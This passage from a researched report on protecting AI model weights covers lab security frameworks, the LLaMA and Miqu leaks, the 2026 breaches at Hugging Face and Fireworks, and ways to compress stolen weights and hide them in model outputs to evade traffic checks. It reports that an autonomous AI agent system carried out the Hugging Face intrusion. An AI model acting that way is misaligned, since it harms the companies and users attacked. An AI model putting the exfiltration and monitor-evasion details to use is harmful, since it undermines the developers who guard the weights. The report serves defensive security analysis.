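Many of the unlisted files contain complete weights, so Anthropic may well treat them as covered. It is less clear whether the standard covers checkpoints, because it applies to a model once the company decides the model needs it, and capability tests usually come late in training. Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic had decided to give its next leading model the stronger protection, but it did not say at which stage of training that protection would start. It also did not say whether it had searched for copies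 researchers had made earlier.

ASL-2, the lower standard on which ASL-3 builds, contains the closest thing Anthropic has to a rule on copies. It calls for strict protocols on copies of weights within company networks and allows storage only on approved, restricted systems, but it sets no maximum number of copies and requires no register of them. Anthropic once included theft by distillation in ASL-2 but removed it in October 2024, saying that models at that level did not yet have dangerous abilities. The company said distillation remained a concern for more capable models, but the ASL-3 security standard does not mention it.

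Partners that host the models must have equivalent controls, including approval of code changes by several people, access logs, separation from other customers and protection against insiders. Anthropic does not name the partners in the report or describe how it checks them.

### From fixed standards to arguments

Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic now uses the term ASL only for safeguards it already has. It found listing required controls for future models too rigid, so the policy now describes what a developer should be able to argue about the risk. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, has one column for Anthropic's own plans and another for industry-wide recommendations to which the company "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit".

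| Ability of the model | Anthropic's own plan on security | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helps beginners make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft of weights |
| Replaces scarce experts in developing new ones | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, for more kinds of use | Security roughly at RAND's SL4 |
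| Automates or dramatically speeds up AI research | Ambitious security research, and central logs of all critical development work | Roughly SL4, plus protection against insiders with the highest access |

Anthropic's firm promise on weights is to keep measures at least as strong as those of ASL-3. It says that "specifics may change", so it could replace a control, such as approval by two people, with another it considers equally good. The industry recommendation in the first row is weaker than the 2025 standard. Anthropic once used almost the same words as that recommendation to describe ASL-2, which it said could stop most opportunistic attackers.

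In the last row, Anthropic recommends that even malicious employees with the greatest access, up to the chief executive, should gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe. This goes far beyond the 2025 standard, but it is a recommendation for models that could transform AI research. Under an exemption relevant to the dispute over cloud companies, developers who are all bound by a credible safety regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights.

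In these recommendations, Anthropic measures success by whether theft would make a catastrophe significantly more likely. This implies an equivalence threshold, since a damaged or compressed copy would count if it could still help someone build a weapon. The policy does not specify a test for whether a particular copy could.

Anthropic sets more detailed goals in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, where it defines security as preventing the theft, sabotage or manipulation of its models. It describes the goals as public targets against which it will grade itself, not hard commitments. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objects that the company promises to make a good argument and also decides what counts as one. The objection applies to security too, although outsiders can still compare Anthropic's later practice with its promise not to fall below ASL-3.

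### Who checks

The 2025 standard required Anthropic to develop plans for audits and to report the findings to its management. Under those plans, independent experts would check the threat analysis, auditors would test a sample of the controls, and skilled outside hackers would periodically attack the company's systems. The standard did not require Anthropic to complete an audit before activation or to publish the results.

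Anthropic reports that outside auditors examined an early design of the ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements. It does not name the auditors or publish their findings, and a design review cannot show how the finished controls perform. The company also holds certifications such as SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001, for which auditors examine how an organisation manages information security. These certifications are useful evidence of orderly practice, but they do not establish that an organised crime group would fail to steal the weights.

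Since version 3.0, the main public account of security has been the Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. Each report describes the safeguards for the models it covers and how well those safeguards work. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the report and send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in overseeing the company. At least 200 employees can read the full text. If Anthropic departs from a safeguard it has described, it may report the change afterwards, usually in the next Risk Report.

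Outside review of a Risk Report is compulsory only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. The trust can also request a review. Anthropic requires reviewers to have no financial interest in the company and to know how to test models for dangerous abilities, but does not specifically require expertise in computer security. The reviewers assess the evidence and reasoning in the report, so a favourable review would not mean that anyone had tested the security by trying to steal the weights. A separate outside review, about once a year, checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures and expressly excludes results.

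### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework ties each dangerous ability to one of RAND's security levels. It recommends controls in line with SL2 for a model that could help with weapons of mass destruction, and SL4 for one that could fully automate AI research. The asset is again the weights. RAND's scale already defines an attacker and a budget for each level, so the company doesn't have to write its own list. However, the levels are recommendations for the whole field, and company bodies judge whether the response to a threshold is adequate.

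The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for several dangerous abilities. It lists security controls for models at the High threshold, such as restricted access, layered defences and third-party audits. The framework is more explicit about outside checks than Google DeepMind's, but its list of controls does not specify what kind of attacker they should withstand, or with what budget. Both companies revise these documents, so the comparison holds only for the versions named.

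### What "ASL-3 security is in place" supports

Even a clear case of theft would not strictly refute Anthropic's claim, because Anthropic promises strong protection against most attackers but does not promise complete protection against any of them.

| Imagined theft | Does it count against the claim? |
|---|---|
| A criminal gang takes over an engineer's account and copies the weights | Yes |
| The same engineer copies the weights and sells them | No |
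| A state agency designs an attack for Anthropic and succeeds | No |
| A cloud company's spies take the weights from one of its own machines | Disputed |
| An employee without access to the weights finds an old checkpoint on an ordinary server | Unclear, since the standard does not mention checkpoints |

Strangers get the same file in the first two thefts, but only the first would show a failure of ASL-3. The phrase is therefore less informative for someone worried about where copies end up than for someone worried about organised crime.

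The phrase supports the modest conclusion that Anthropic has analysed how outsiders might steal its weights, spent money on stopping them, and judged the result good enough for the models concerned. That judgement is largely the company's own. The Financial Times report that placed Anthropic at or just below RAND's SL3 is weak evidence, but it fits a standard that excludes insiders with access. Anthropic's decision to delay a pre-training run while it strengthened its safeguards against theft is more informative about newer models, since it suggests that the company did not consider its existing security sufficient for the next one.

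## Copies held by researchers, customers and governments

Anthropic's critics worried that cloud staff might access its weights without permission. Developers also give weights to outsiders on purpose, for research, business or government work. A recipient can then lose or publish the files, however well the developer guards its own copies. In the two best-documented leaks of capable models, outsiders already had the weights with the developer's permission.

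### LLaMA, 2023

Meta announced a language model called LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. The company wanted to help researchers who lacked the computing power to train such models. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), academic researchers, industry research laboratories and people affiliated with government or civil society organisations could apply for access, and Meta would decide case by case. The licence allowed only noncommercial use. Approved applicants could download the weights, which gave each of them a complete copy of the model.

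A week later, on 3 March, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. The files spread by torrent, in which users send pieces of a file directly to one another, so no central server has to store it. According to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, LLaMA was then the most powerful language model the public could download. One person proposed that Meta add the torrent link to its own page for the model's code.

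Futurism inferred that the leaker probably had early access, since Meta had given the model only to selected people. That is plausible, but the leaker may instead have obtained the files by deceit, since a Meta spokesperson told CyberScoop that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process". Meta defended how it had released the model, and Fortune (2023) reported that the company would not give up its open research.

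Meta also asked websites to take the model down. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, osanseviero posted a staff notice, *Legal issue(s)*, announcing that Meta had asked for one page to be removed as an unauthorised distribution and inviting both sides to comment in public. Hugging Face complied with Meta's requests to remove copies of the weights. On 20 March a contractor sent the code-sharing site GitHub Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), which asserted Meta's rights in LLaMA and named a repository called llama-dl. Users had copied that repository so often that GitHub applied the notice to a network of 403 repositories. However, llama-dl contained a script for downloading the weights from elsewhere, so the notice removed copies of the script but not the weights themselves.

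Takedowns like these still have some effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes removal from such platforms as a significant barrier for many casual malicious users, though motivated people can still find copies that others have stored or reposted. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, thought this was the worst outcome for LLaMA. He told CyberScoop that the model remained relatively closed to the general public but was "accessible to every malicious actor that seeks it out".

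Meta released only four models, so it could easily have listed the files, but a complete list of holders would have been much harder to make. In June 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, writing for the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), asked Meta how many researchers it had approved, how it had vetted them and what it had done to track the model since. Even a full register of approved applicants would have left out the colleagues who shared their computers, the administrators who ran them and the backups those administrators made. At 16 bits per parameter, the four models together take up about 236 GB, which fits on a portable drive.

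Recipients could also create files that Meta had never had. Researchers at Stanford trained LLaMA further to make a chatbot called Alpaca. The university took its public demonstration down soon afterwards, but a fine-tuned model like Alpaca is a complete, slightly altered copy of the original, and Meta's list of four files would not have included it.

When a model is given to a large group, each recipient has to be extremely reliable to keep it from leaking. Suppose Meta had approved 1,000 applicants (an invented number) and wanted a 95 per cent chance that none of them would leak the model. If they were all equally reliable and acted independently, each could have at most about a 1 in 19,500 chance of leaking it, and no application form can establish that a stranger is that reliable.

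The senators asked whether Meta had considered giving researchers access through an API, or letting them use the model in a restricted environment run by Meta. Either option would have kept the weights under Meta's control, in line with RAND's advice to let people work with a model through interfaces that prevent copying. The senators acknowledged that a full copy allows kinds of research and testing that closed systems do not.

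### Miqu, 2024

The French company Mistral lost control of a model in a different form. On about 28 January 2024, a user called Miqu Dev posted files labelled "miqu-1-70b" on Hugging Face, and a link to them appeared on 4chan the same day. VentureBeat reports that the model used the same prompt format as Mistral's models and came close to GPT-4, the leading model of the time, on one test. The Decoder reports that it equalled or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open model, in most early tests by users.

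Some users suspected that Mistral had leaked the model for publicity. Within days its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". He confirmed that the files were a quantized and watermarked version of an old model, which Mistral had retrained from Meta's openly released Llama 2 to start work quickly with a few selected customers. He left a comment on Hugging Face suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", rather than demanding that the site remove the files.

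Mensch didn't name the customer or say how many others had received the model. He also didn't explain the watermark, a hidden mark that lets a developer recognise its own model. A watermark helps only after a leak, and it can show which customer's copy leaked only if each customer received a differently marked one.

In the discussion under Mensch's comment, *Might consider attribution*, one user said people had already converted the leaked model back to 16 bits several times. Another noted that the result is worse than the original 16-bit weights, because conversion cannot restore the precision that quantization removed. A third replied that people could still train it further. One person claimed to be running the model without a graphics chip, on a rented server for $30 a month. These remarks are anonymous and unverified, but they fit what is known about open models of that size.

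If Mistral's protected set had contained only its original 16-bit weights, it would have excluded both the quantized copy that leaked and the 16-bit versions users made from that copy. Those versions are as large as the original but contain slightly different numbers, so a search for exact duplicates of Mistral's file would not find them.

The customer had permission to hold the model, but one of its employees published it. To judge the risk, Mistral would have needed to know both which customers had the files and how many people at each one could copy them.

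Mensch said Mistral had distributed the model "quite openly", so the company may never have tried to control every copy. The leak is therefore poor evidence about how well strict controls work, though it is better evidence that a model can leak through a customer without anyone breaking into the developer's systems.

### Why one count finds leaks and another finds no thefts

In 2024, RAND counted one or arguably two irreversible leaks, referring to LLaMA and the Mistral model. This seems to conflict with the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found "no confirmed, publicly documented instances of model weight theft" as of December 2025, almost two years after the Mistral leak. RAND did not specify which leak was the doubtful case. It could be either, since Meta had offered LLaMA to researchers around the world, and the Mistral model was old and leaked only in quantized form.

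The two findings are compatible because one concerns leaks and the other concerns thefts. A leak occurs whenever copies escape the developer's control. Theft, in the ordinary sense, requires someone to take files they had no right to have. If an approved researcher published LLaMA, that person broke the terms of access but had received the files legitimately. RAND would count this as a leak, while Bengio and colleagues could leave it out of a count of thefts.

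Bengio and colleagues' finding on theft comes in a discussion of closed models. On their scale of access, a model is closed if outsiders can't use it at all or can use it only through an app or an API, and open-weight if its weights are available for download. In its first week, LLaMA fitted neither category well, because approved outsiders could download it but the general public could not. The Mistral model was in a similar position.

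| Question | LLaMA | Miqu |
|---|---|---|
| Did outsiders already have the weights with permission? | Yes, approved researchers | Yes, early-access customers |
| Who published them? | Not established | A customer's employee, according to Mensch |
| Did the publisher break into the developer's systems? | No evidence of it | No, on Mensch's account |
| Did the developer permanently lose control of copies? | Yes | Yes |
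| Was it a leak? | Yes | Yes |
| Was it theft of a closed model? | Doubtful | Doubtful |

The last row is open to doubt. If the person who leaked LLaMA had used a false application to get it, many people would call that theft. One angry user in the discussion about Miqu called it a "STOLEN model", and a court might agree that an employee who publishes an employer's confidential files stole them. A developer that reports no thefts should therefore say whether it counts copies that authorised recipients passed on.

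Bengio and colleagues also limited their finding to confirmed, public cases. A developer may miss a theft or keep quiet about it, and many of RAND's experts warned that top-tier state attacks seldom become public. The finding is therefore weak evidence that no state has a stolen model, but stronger evidence that no thief has posted stolen weights online, because other people would probably have noticed.

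### Breaches in 2026

No confirmed theft of a leading closed model's weights appears to have become public between December 2025 and early November 2026. But intruders did get into two companies that store or run models for others.

In July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an attacker had uploaded a malicious dataset, which exploited flaws in the company's data-processing system to run code on its servers. The attacker then collected credentials and moved into other parts of the internal network over a weekend, according to The Indian Express' *Hugging Face confirms data breach by AI agent*. An autonomous AI agent system carried out the whole campaign. OpenAI later concluded in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) that its own agents were probably responsible.

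Hugging Face found no evidence that the attacker had tampered with public models, but it was still investigating whether any customer or partner data had been stolen. An intruder can copy a file without changing it, so finding no evidence of tampering doesn't rule out theft. The theft of private models would matter more for control, because copying a public model would reveal nothing new.

Fireworks AI, which helps other companies run AI models, suffered two breaches in October. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that a criminal group stole billing information and "secrets", meaning passwords, keys and similar data that give people or programs access to a system. Fireworks discovered that breach on 6 October. On 23 October criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted the company's research machines, and the next day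 they used the provider to reach those machines and run their own program. *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Fireworks notified customers on 9 November.

The intruders gained access to datasets and "other AI-related data". That phrase could include weights, but it isn't confirmation that anyone took them. The breach also shows how long a chain of holders can be. Notion, a software company, warned that the breaches had affected some of its customers. Notion depended on Fireworks, which depended on a cloud provider. If a developer had put its weights on the Fireworks research machines and listed only Fireworks as a holder, its list would have omitted the company through which the criminals got in.

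### Four senses of "having" a model

People use "have" for four relationships to a model. Someone possesses a model if its files are on machines or drives they control. They can copy it if they can make another readable set of the weights. They can use it if they can send it requests and get answers. They own it if the law lets them decide what others may do with it. One person may have only one of these relationships, or all four.

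| Party | Possesses the files | Can make a readable copy | Can use the model | Owns it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, after the LLaMA leak | Yes | Yes | Yes | Claims to |
| A researcher Meta approved | Yes | Yes | Yes, for noncommercial research | No |
| Someone who downloaded the leaked files | Yes | Yes | Yes, without permission | No |
| A storage company with an encrypted backup and no key | Yes | No | No | No |
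| An engineer with remote access to the readable files | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| A chatbot customer | No | No | Yes | No |
| A thief with that customer's password | No | No | Yes, until someone closes the account | No |

A claim to control every copy is mainly about who has the model's files or can copy them, since anyone in either position is a holder. Ownership gives the developer legal remedies but little practical control. Meta asserted its rights in LLaMA under penalty of perjury, and GitHub acted on the claim, but Meta could not send a notice to every private computer with a copy. Conversely, a developer may give up some of its legal rights, for example by licensing a model to a partner, and still be the only party with the files.

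### OpenAI's model at Los Alamos

In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would install o1 or another model from the same series at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons for the US government. OpenAI would work with Microsoft to install the model on Venado, a supercomputer that Los Alamos planned to put on a classified network. Scientists at two other weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share the model.

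OpenAI did not explain in its announcement how the weights would get to Venado. A classified network has no ordinary connection to the internet, so staff would probably have to carry them in on physical drives. A complete list of copies would then have to include the drives and any computer used to load or check them, as well as Venado.

The laboratory runs Venado, but a contractor, Triad National Security, runs the laboratory for the US Department of Energy, so the people who administer Venado may work for a company and not directly for the government. A list of OpenAI's holders that named only "the US government" would leave these people out, just as a list of Mistral's customers would leave out those customers' employees.

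The announcement also left open who could read or delete the weights. Administrators can normally read and delete any file on the computers they manage. OpenAI could prevent them from reading the weights by encrypting the files and letting only the accelerators use the key, but it didn't announce that it had done so. If the network is isolated, OpenAI can't delete the model remotely. It would have to ask the laboratory to delete the files and any backups, or send someone with permission to enter.

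OpenAI said researchers with security clearances would review uses of the model and advise on safety. That gives the company some influence over how the laboratories use it, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI controls the files. In the table's terms, the laboratory possesses the model and can use it, its administrators can probably copy it, and OpenAI presumably still owns it.

A nuclear weapons laboratory that has guarded secrets from foreign states for decades may protect the weights better than OpenAI does. But OpenAI could no longer truthfully claim to be the only holder. It could claim that every copy is with a named holder if it names the laboratory and its contractor and has some way to check what they do with the files.

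### Cloud companies as holders

Cloud companies can hold copies in many more places. According to Amazon's documentation for Bedrock, its service for using models from several developers, Amazon keeps a separate account for each developer in each region where it offers the service. After a developer delivers a model, Amazon copies the software for running it into those accounts. Amazon's Bedrock team owns and operates the accounts, and the developer has no access to them.

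Amazon designed this arrangement partly to assure customers that developers can't read their prompts. It also means that a developer can't inspect the accounts where its own model runs. Five developers in ten regions would need 50 accounts. Each account may serve the model from many machines, so counting the accounts wouldn't give the number of copies.

The documentation gives less detail about which Amazon employees, if any, could read the weights. A developer would need to know whether the protection that keeps Amazon's staff from reading customers' data also applies to Bedrock's own accounts, and who can change that protection. Anthropic contractually requires partners to match its own controls, but outsiders can't tell how well this safeguard works.

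Contracts can also give a cloud company rights that go beyond hosting. When OpenAI and Microsoft revised their partnership in October 2025, they announced that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models would last until 2032 and that Microsoft would keep rights to model weights. Microsoft does not own the models. OpenAI could truthfully say that no other company can run them without its permission, but only because it gave Microsoft that permission years in advance.

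A developer that uses several clouds therefore needs to find out from each provider where the weights are readable, who can change the access rules and what happens to the files when the contract ends. It also needs to ask about subcontractors, because the October attackers reached Fireworks through one.

### Using a model without copying it

A person can misuse a hosted model without having a copy. For example, the people Anthropic banned for work that could support biological weapons had access to Claude's answers but not its weights, so Anthropic could cut them off by closing their accounts.

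Stolen credentials can lead to either kind of incident. A key to a customer's account usually lets a thief send requests to a model at the customer's expense. The host can stop this by cancelling the key. An administrator's key may let the thief download the weights, and cancelling the key afterwards doesn't recover them. Greig reports that Fireworks has been revoking compromised credentials since its breaches. This protects against further use, but the company also has to find out what each key gave access to and whether anyone used it to copy files before it was cancelled.

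Intruders ran a program on the Fireworks research machines in 2026, a confirmed case of unauthorised use of hosted computers. The program could have been a model, a tool for copying data or something unrelated, such as cryptocurrency-mining software. To tell whether such an incident produced an unauthorised copy of a model, investigators need records of which files the program read and how much data left the machine. A host that keeps only a list of logins can confirm the intrusion but can't tell the developer whether the intruders took the weights.

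## Compressed copies and limits on outgoing data

Records of outgoing traffic help investigators determine after a break-in whether an intruder took a model, but a developer can also limit that traffic in advance. Model weights take up terabytes and a chat answer only a few kilobytes, so a limit could leave enough capacity for answers while making the weights take weeks or months to steal. The limit can work even if an intruder has taken over the servers. But it only protects against theft over the network, and it is less effective the more a thief can compress the files.

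### How long a transfer takes

The time needed to send a model over a connection, in seconds, is

time = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ (8 × bytes per second)

where the 8 converts bytes into bits. The table applies this to a model with one trillion parameters. The last column turns the formula round and gives the cap that would make the transfer take a year.

| Bits per parameter | Size of the copy | Time at 1 MB per second | Cap for a one-year transfer |
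|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 TB | 23 days | 63 KB per second |
| 4 | 500 GB | 5.8 days | 16 KB per second |
| 1 | 125 GB | 1.4 days | 4 KB per second |

The thief chooses how far to compress the copy, and therefore which row applies. Under a cap of 1 MB per second, stealing the developer's 16-bit files would take three weeks, but stealing a copy compressed to one bit per parameter would take a day and a half. A developer that considers only its own files may therefore overestimate how long it has to notice a theft. It has to base the cap on the smallest copy that would still pass the equivalence threshold. A lower threshold allows a smaller copy, so it requires a tighter cap.

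How long the transfer should take depends on what the cap is for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers similar limits on the links between groups of chips, to stop a country from secretly training one model across several groups. Making each exchange of data between groups take ten hours might be enough to discourage such training, but a limit that let a thief take the weights in ten hours would not prevent theft.

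The cap must also apply to the combined outgoing data of all copies of the model. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* gives the example of a thief who takes one ten-thousandth of the weights from each of 10,000 servers at the same time. Suppose ten sites run the trillion-parameter model and each may send 4 KB per second. A thief inside all ten could collect a one-bit copy in about five weeks, instead of the year it would take from one site. To divide a single allowance among its sites, a developer needs a complete inventory of the machines that hold the weights.

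### Why a thief can compress further

A company that compresses a model to serve customers runs the compressed version for every request, so it needs a format that is fast and accurate without further processing. In practice, companies rarely go below 4 bits per parameter. A thief needs to rebuild the model only once, and even if that takes a week and costs thousands of dollars, the rebuilt model runs at normal speed. This makes it worthwhile to steal a rough approximation of the weights and repair it afterwards by further training.

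*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* tested how rough the approximation can be. The researchers compressed two small open-weight models, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B (1.5 and 7 billion parameters), and retrained them on public data. They then tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25 per cent. For comparison, they also tested AQLM, a leading method for compressing models for normal use.

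| Model | Bits per parameter | Score after compression and retraining | Score with AQLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | Uncompressed | 56.5 | |
| | 2.03 | 55.5 | 50.7 |
| | 1.15 | 54.9 | 23.5 |
| | 0.58 | 48.4 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2-7B | Uncompressed | 70.5 | |
| | 3.01 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| | 2.26 | 61.2 | 60.3 |
| | 1.5 | 48.5 | 34.0 |

At 1.15 bits, the smaller model did no better than guessing when compressed with AQLM, while the researchers' copy lost only 1.6 points. The repair used one billion tokens of text, about 0.014 per cent of the original training text. A model trained on the same text from random weights scored 25.6, so the repaired copy's knowledge came from the compressed weights, not the repair. If the same share held for a $100 million training run, the repair would cost about $14,000. A developer should therefore treat a one-bit copy as a copy of the model, because almost any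 adversary with a budget could afford to repair it.

The results are less dramatic than the abstract's claim of 16 to 100 times compression "with minimal trade-offs". Going from 16 bits to 1.15 compresses the model 14 times. The 1.15-bit copy was also noticeably worse than the original at predicting ordinary text, damage that the exam scores don't fully reflect. A 0.58-bit copy, compressed 28 times, lost eight points on the exam.

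The paper also suggests that larger models compress better, but the exam results don't show this. The 7-billion-parameter model lost nine points at 2.26 bits, possibly because the researchers retrained it on only 50 million tokens, a twentieth of what the smaller model received. The figure of 0.1 bits per parameter for Llama-3-70B refers only to how closely the compressed weights matched the originals. The researchers lacked the resources to test whether that copy still worked. For now, a developer could reasonably plan for one bit per parameter and treat 0.1 as an open risk. At 0.1 bits, the trillion-parameter model could be sent out in three and a half hours at 1 MB per second.

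### What compression does to transfer times

The same paper estimates how long a theft would take from a service like ChatGPT. It assumes the company inspects outgoing traffic, so the intruder has to hide the weights in normal-looking answers to accounts the intruder controls. The time in days is the size of the copy divided by the amount of data the intruder can hide per day. The following times are for a model with 1.8 trillion parameters, 200,000 accounts out of 100 million, and a tenth of each answer available for hidden data.

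| What each user receives per day | 16-bit weights | Weights compressed 32 times |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The above and 30 minutes of audio | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |
| The above and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The paper also assumes that the company has a 0.1 per cent chance of detecting the intruder each day. An intruder using text alone would then have a 0.25 per cent chance of stealing the full weights undetected and an 83 per cent chance of stealing the compressed ones. Compressing the weights 32 times leaves half a bit per parameter, close to the level at which the small model lost eight points. At 1.15 bits per parameter, the theft would take about 430 days and succeed 65 per cent of the time.

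The detection rate in these estimates is a guess, and it stays the same however active the intruder is. The estimates also leave out the work of compressing the weights on the company's own servers, which the company might notice. The comparison between rows is more reliable than any single figure, and it shows that the type of output matters even more than compression. Adding one image per user makes the theft 51 times faster.

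This suggests a fairly simple defence, which the paper also recommends. A company can generate images, audio and video on separate servers that don't hold the language model's weights, and limit the connection between those servers and the ones that do. The servers with the weights then send out only text.

### Making the weights harder to steal

The researchers also tried three ways of changing the weights. One was to train the model so that its weights compress less well. This made a copy of a given quality only 3 to 10 per cent larger, which would add 1 to 3.5 hours to the 35-hour transfer of a one-bit copy.

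Another defence was to keep rearranging the weights in ways that leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so that pieces stolen at different times would not fit together. The researchers found that an attacker could easily reverse this for a single layer, but that recovering a whole model was much harder, so the method may still slow a thief down.

The researchers thought most highly of forensic watermarks that record which server a copy came from and when. Adding a watermark took a tenth of a second, and they could still read it without errors after fine-tuning the model. They did not test whether someone could deliberately remove it. A developer with many serving replicas could use such watermarks to find out which replica leaked.

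### Checking the answers for hidden data

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* tries to reduce the amount of data an intruder can hide in text. It describes the problem as a game in which an adversary controls the server that runs the model and receives a random string of bits representing the weights. The adversary sends out an answer, and a checker decides whether to flag it. The adversary wins if the answer isn't flagged and an outside partner can reconstruct the whole string from it. A good checker makes this very unlikely while rarely flagging honest answers.

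The game leaves out several other ways to steal a model, including physical theft, uploads from a developer's laptop and signals hidden in the timing of messages. It also depends on some strong assumptions:

- The checking server is secure even though the intruder controls the main one.
- A tamper-proof log records every request and answer.
- The intruder can't predict which answers the checker will examine.
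- The intruder can't influence the random numbers used to generate the text.

A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next token and then choosing one at random according to those probabilities. The random numbers come from a starting value called a seed. If the company records the seed, a trusted server can repeat the calculation later and should get almost the same text. Because computers round numbers slightly differently, more than one token could be a legitimate result at about 2 per cent of positions. An intruder who wants to avoid detection can hide data only in the choice between those tokens.

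The number of acceptable tokens at each position therefore limits how much data an answer can hide. A position with one acceptable token carries no information, one with two carries one bit, and a free choice from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries about 17 bits. An unchecked answer of 500 tokens could hide up to 8,500 bits. If checking leaves two acceptable tokens at 2 per cent of positions and one everywhere else, an answer of the same length can hide about ten bits.

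The researchers tested the method on four open-weight models, using 500 requests from real users. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, they calculated that an intruder could use less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic's capacity without being detected, which would make a theft take at least 200 times as long. They based this limit on the tokens their checker would accept and did not stage an attack. The result is more general because it doesn't depend on one attacker's skill, but an intruder might find requests for which the checker would accept more tokens than it does for ordinary ones.

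In the paper's example, a thief who could copy out a full 1 TB model in about a day would need more than 200 days under this method. If the file holds 16-bit weights and the thief takes a one-bit copy, the theft would take only about 12.5 days. A developer using this method should therefore set the length of the secret string in the game to the size of the smallest useful copy, and should use the same size when setting a cap.

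Checking an answer takes less computing than writing one, because the model can process a finished answer in one pass. The company can also check just a random sample. If one answer in a hundred contains hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one that does. But unless the company holds answers back until it has checked them, the data will already have left when the company detects it. A fast thief who doesn't mind being caught could finish before then, so the company also needs a hard cap on outgoing data.

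It is unclear how much trouble false alarms would cause, because the paper gives their rate as below 1 per cent in its abstract and 0.01 per cent in its list of contributions. If the rate applies to each token, an honest 500-token answer would trigger up to five false alarms on average at the higher rate, but only about one such answer in twenty would trigger any at the lower rate.

### The dispute among RAND's experts

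In 2024, RAND reported a "heated debate" among its experts about limiting the output of systems that can access the weights. Some considered such limits an extremely useful defence that would hardly affect legitimate use. Others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use. Later research partly supports both sides.

Supporters of caps on outgoing data argue that they work because if only 10 GB leaves a data centre over its network, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB that way, whatever method they used. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) starts from this point. Sceptics can reply that 10 GB may hold much more of a model than its developer expects. This is a reason to set the cap lower, but it doesn't make caps useless.

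A lower cap is harder to reconcile with legitimate use. A service with 100 million users who each receive ten pages of text a day sends out 3 TB a day, or 35 MB per second. At one bit per parameter, a copy of a model with 1.8 trillion parameters is 225 GB, which is less than two hours of that traffic. A cap that allows the normal traffic therefore could not hold back the copy for long.

The developer can also compress the model's outputs. In 2024, Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* proposed placing a weaker model, whose loss the developer could accept, on both sides of the restricted connection. The stronger model's server would send only the information that the weaker model needs to reproduce the answer. Text that the weaker model can predict takes almost no data to send.

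Rinberg and colleagues tested this kind of compression on real chat conversations. Using small adapters trained for different topics, a 7-billion-parameter model losslessly compressed the text to 9 per cent of its original size, or roughly one and a half bits per token. At that rate, the 100 million users would need about 125 GB a day, so the 225 GB copy would equal nearly two days of traffic instead of less than two hours. That is a real improvement, but two days is still far too short for a company to rely on the cap alone.

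Upload limits protect a model better when it has fewer users. Redwood Research argued that a developer's most powerful model may generate about as many tokens in its lifetime as it has parameters, though the total could be a few orders of magnitude higher. A reply in the LessWrong discussion of *preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* calls this similarity "a core assumption" of the method. Since an uncompressed token is about 17 bits and an uncompressed weight is 16, the outputs and the weights would then be about the same size. They would remain close in size after compression, which reduces a token to about 1.5 bits and a weight to about 1.15. To steal the weights, an intruder would have to take over nearly all of the model's lifetime output. The argument fails for smaller, popular models, which generate far more tokens than they have parameters.

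The Redwood Research post gives a 25 per cent chance that limits on outgoing data could cheaply force thieves to break into the building, and a 60 per cent chance that they would at least be a useful extra defence. Its author says he is not a security expert.

Rinberg and colleagues also tested a much stricter limit. A small model, Claude Haiku, answered a question, asked a larger model, Claude Opus, ten yes-or-no questions about its answer, and then revised it. Only ten bits had to leave Opus's server. On problems that Opus could solve and Haiku could not, this corrected between 7 and 72 per cent of Haiku's answers, depending on the test. On the easier tests, Haiku did almost as well when it answered its own questions, so a large part of the improvement came from checking its work. Opus was also given the correct solutions, which it would not have in normal use. Customers limited to ten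 bits per answer would therefore lose most of what they pay for on hard problems, as the sceptics feared.

Supporters of a cap on outgoing data are right about text from a model with relatively few users, but sceptics are right about mass-market services, especially those that send images or audio from the same servers. For those services, checking outputs offers more protection than a cap alone. *Aggressive Compression* estimates that an intruder able to use a tenth of the traffic from a text-only service would need 188 days to steal the compressed weights. Reducing that share to 0.5 per cent would lengthen the theft to about ten years. The comparison is rough because the two papers measure traffic differently.

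### The condition in the SL5 standard

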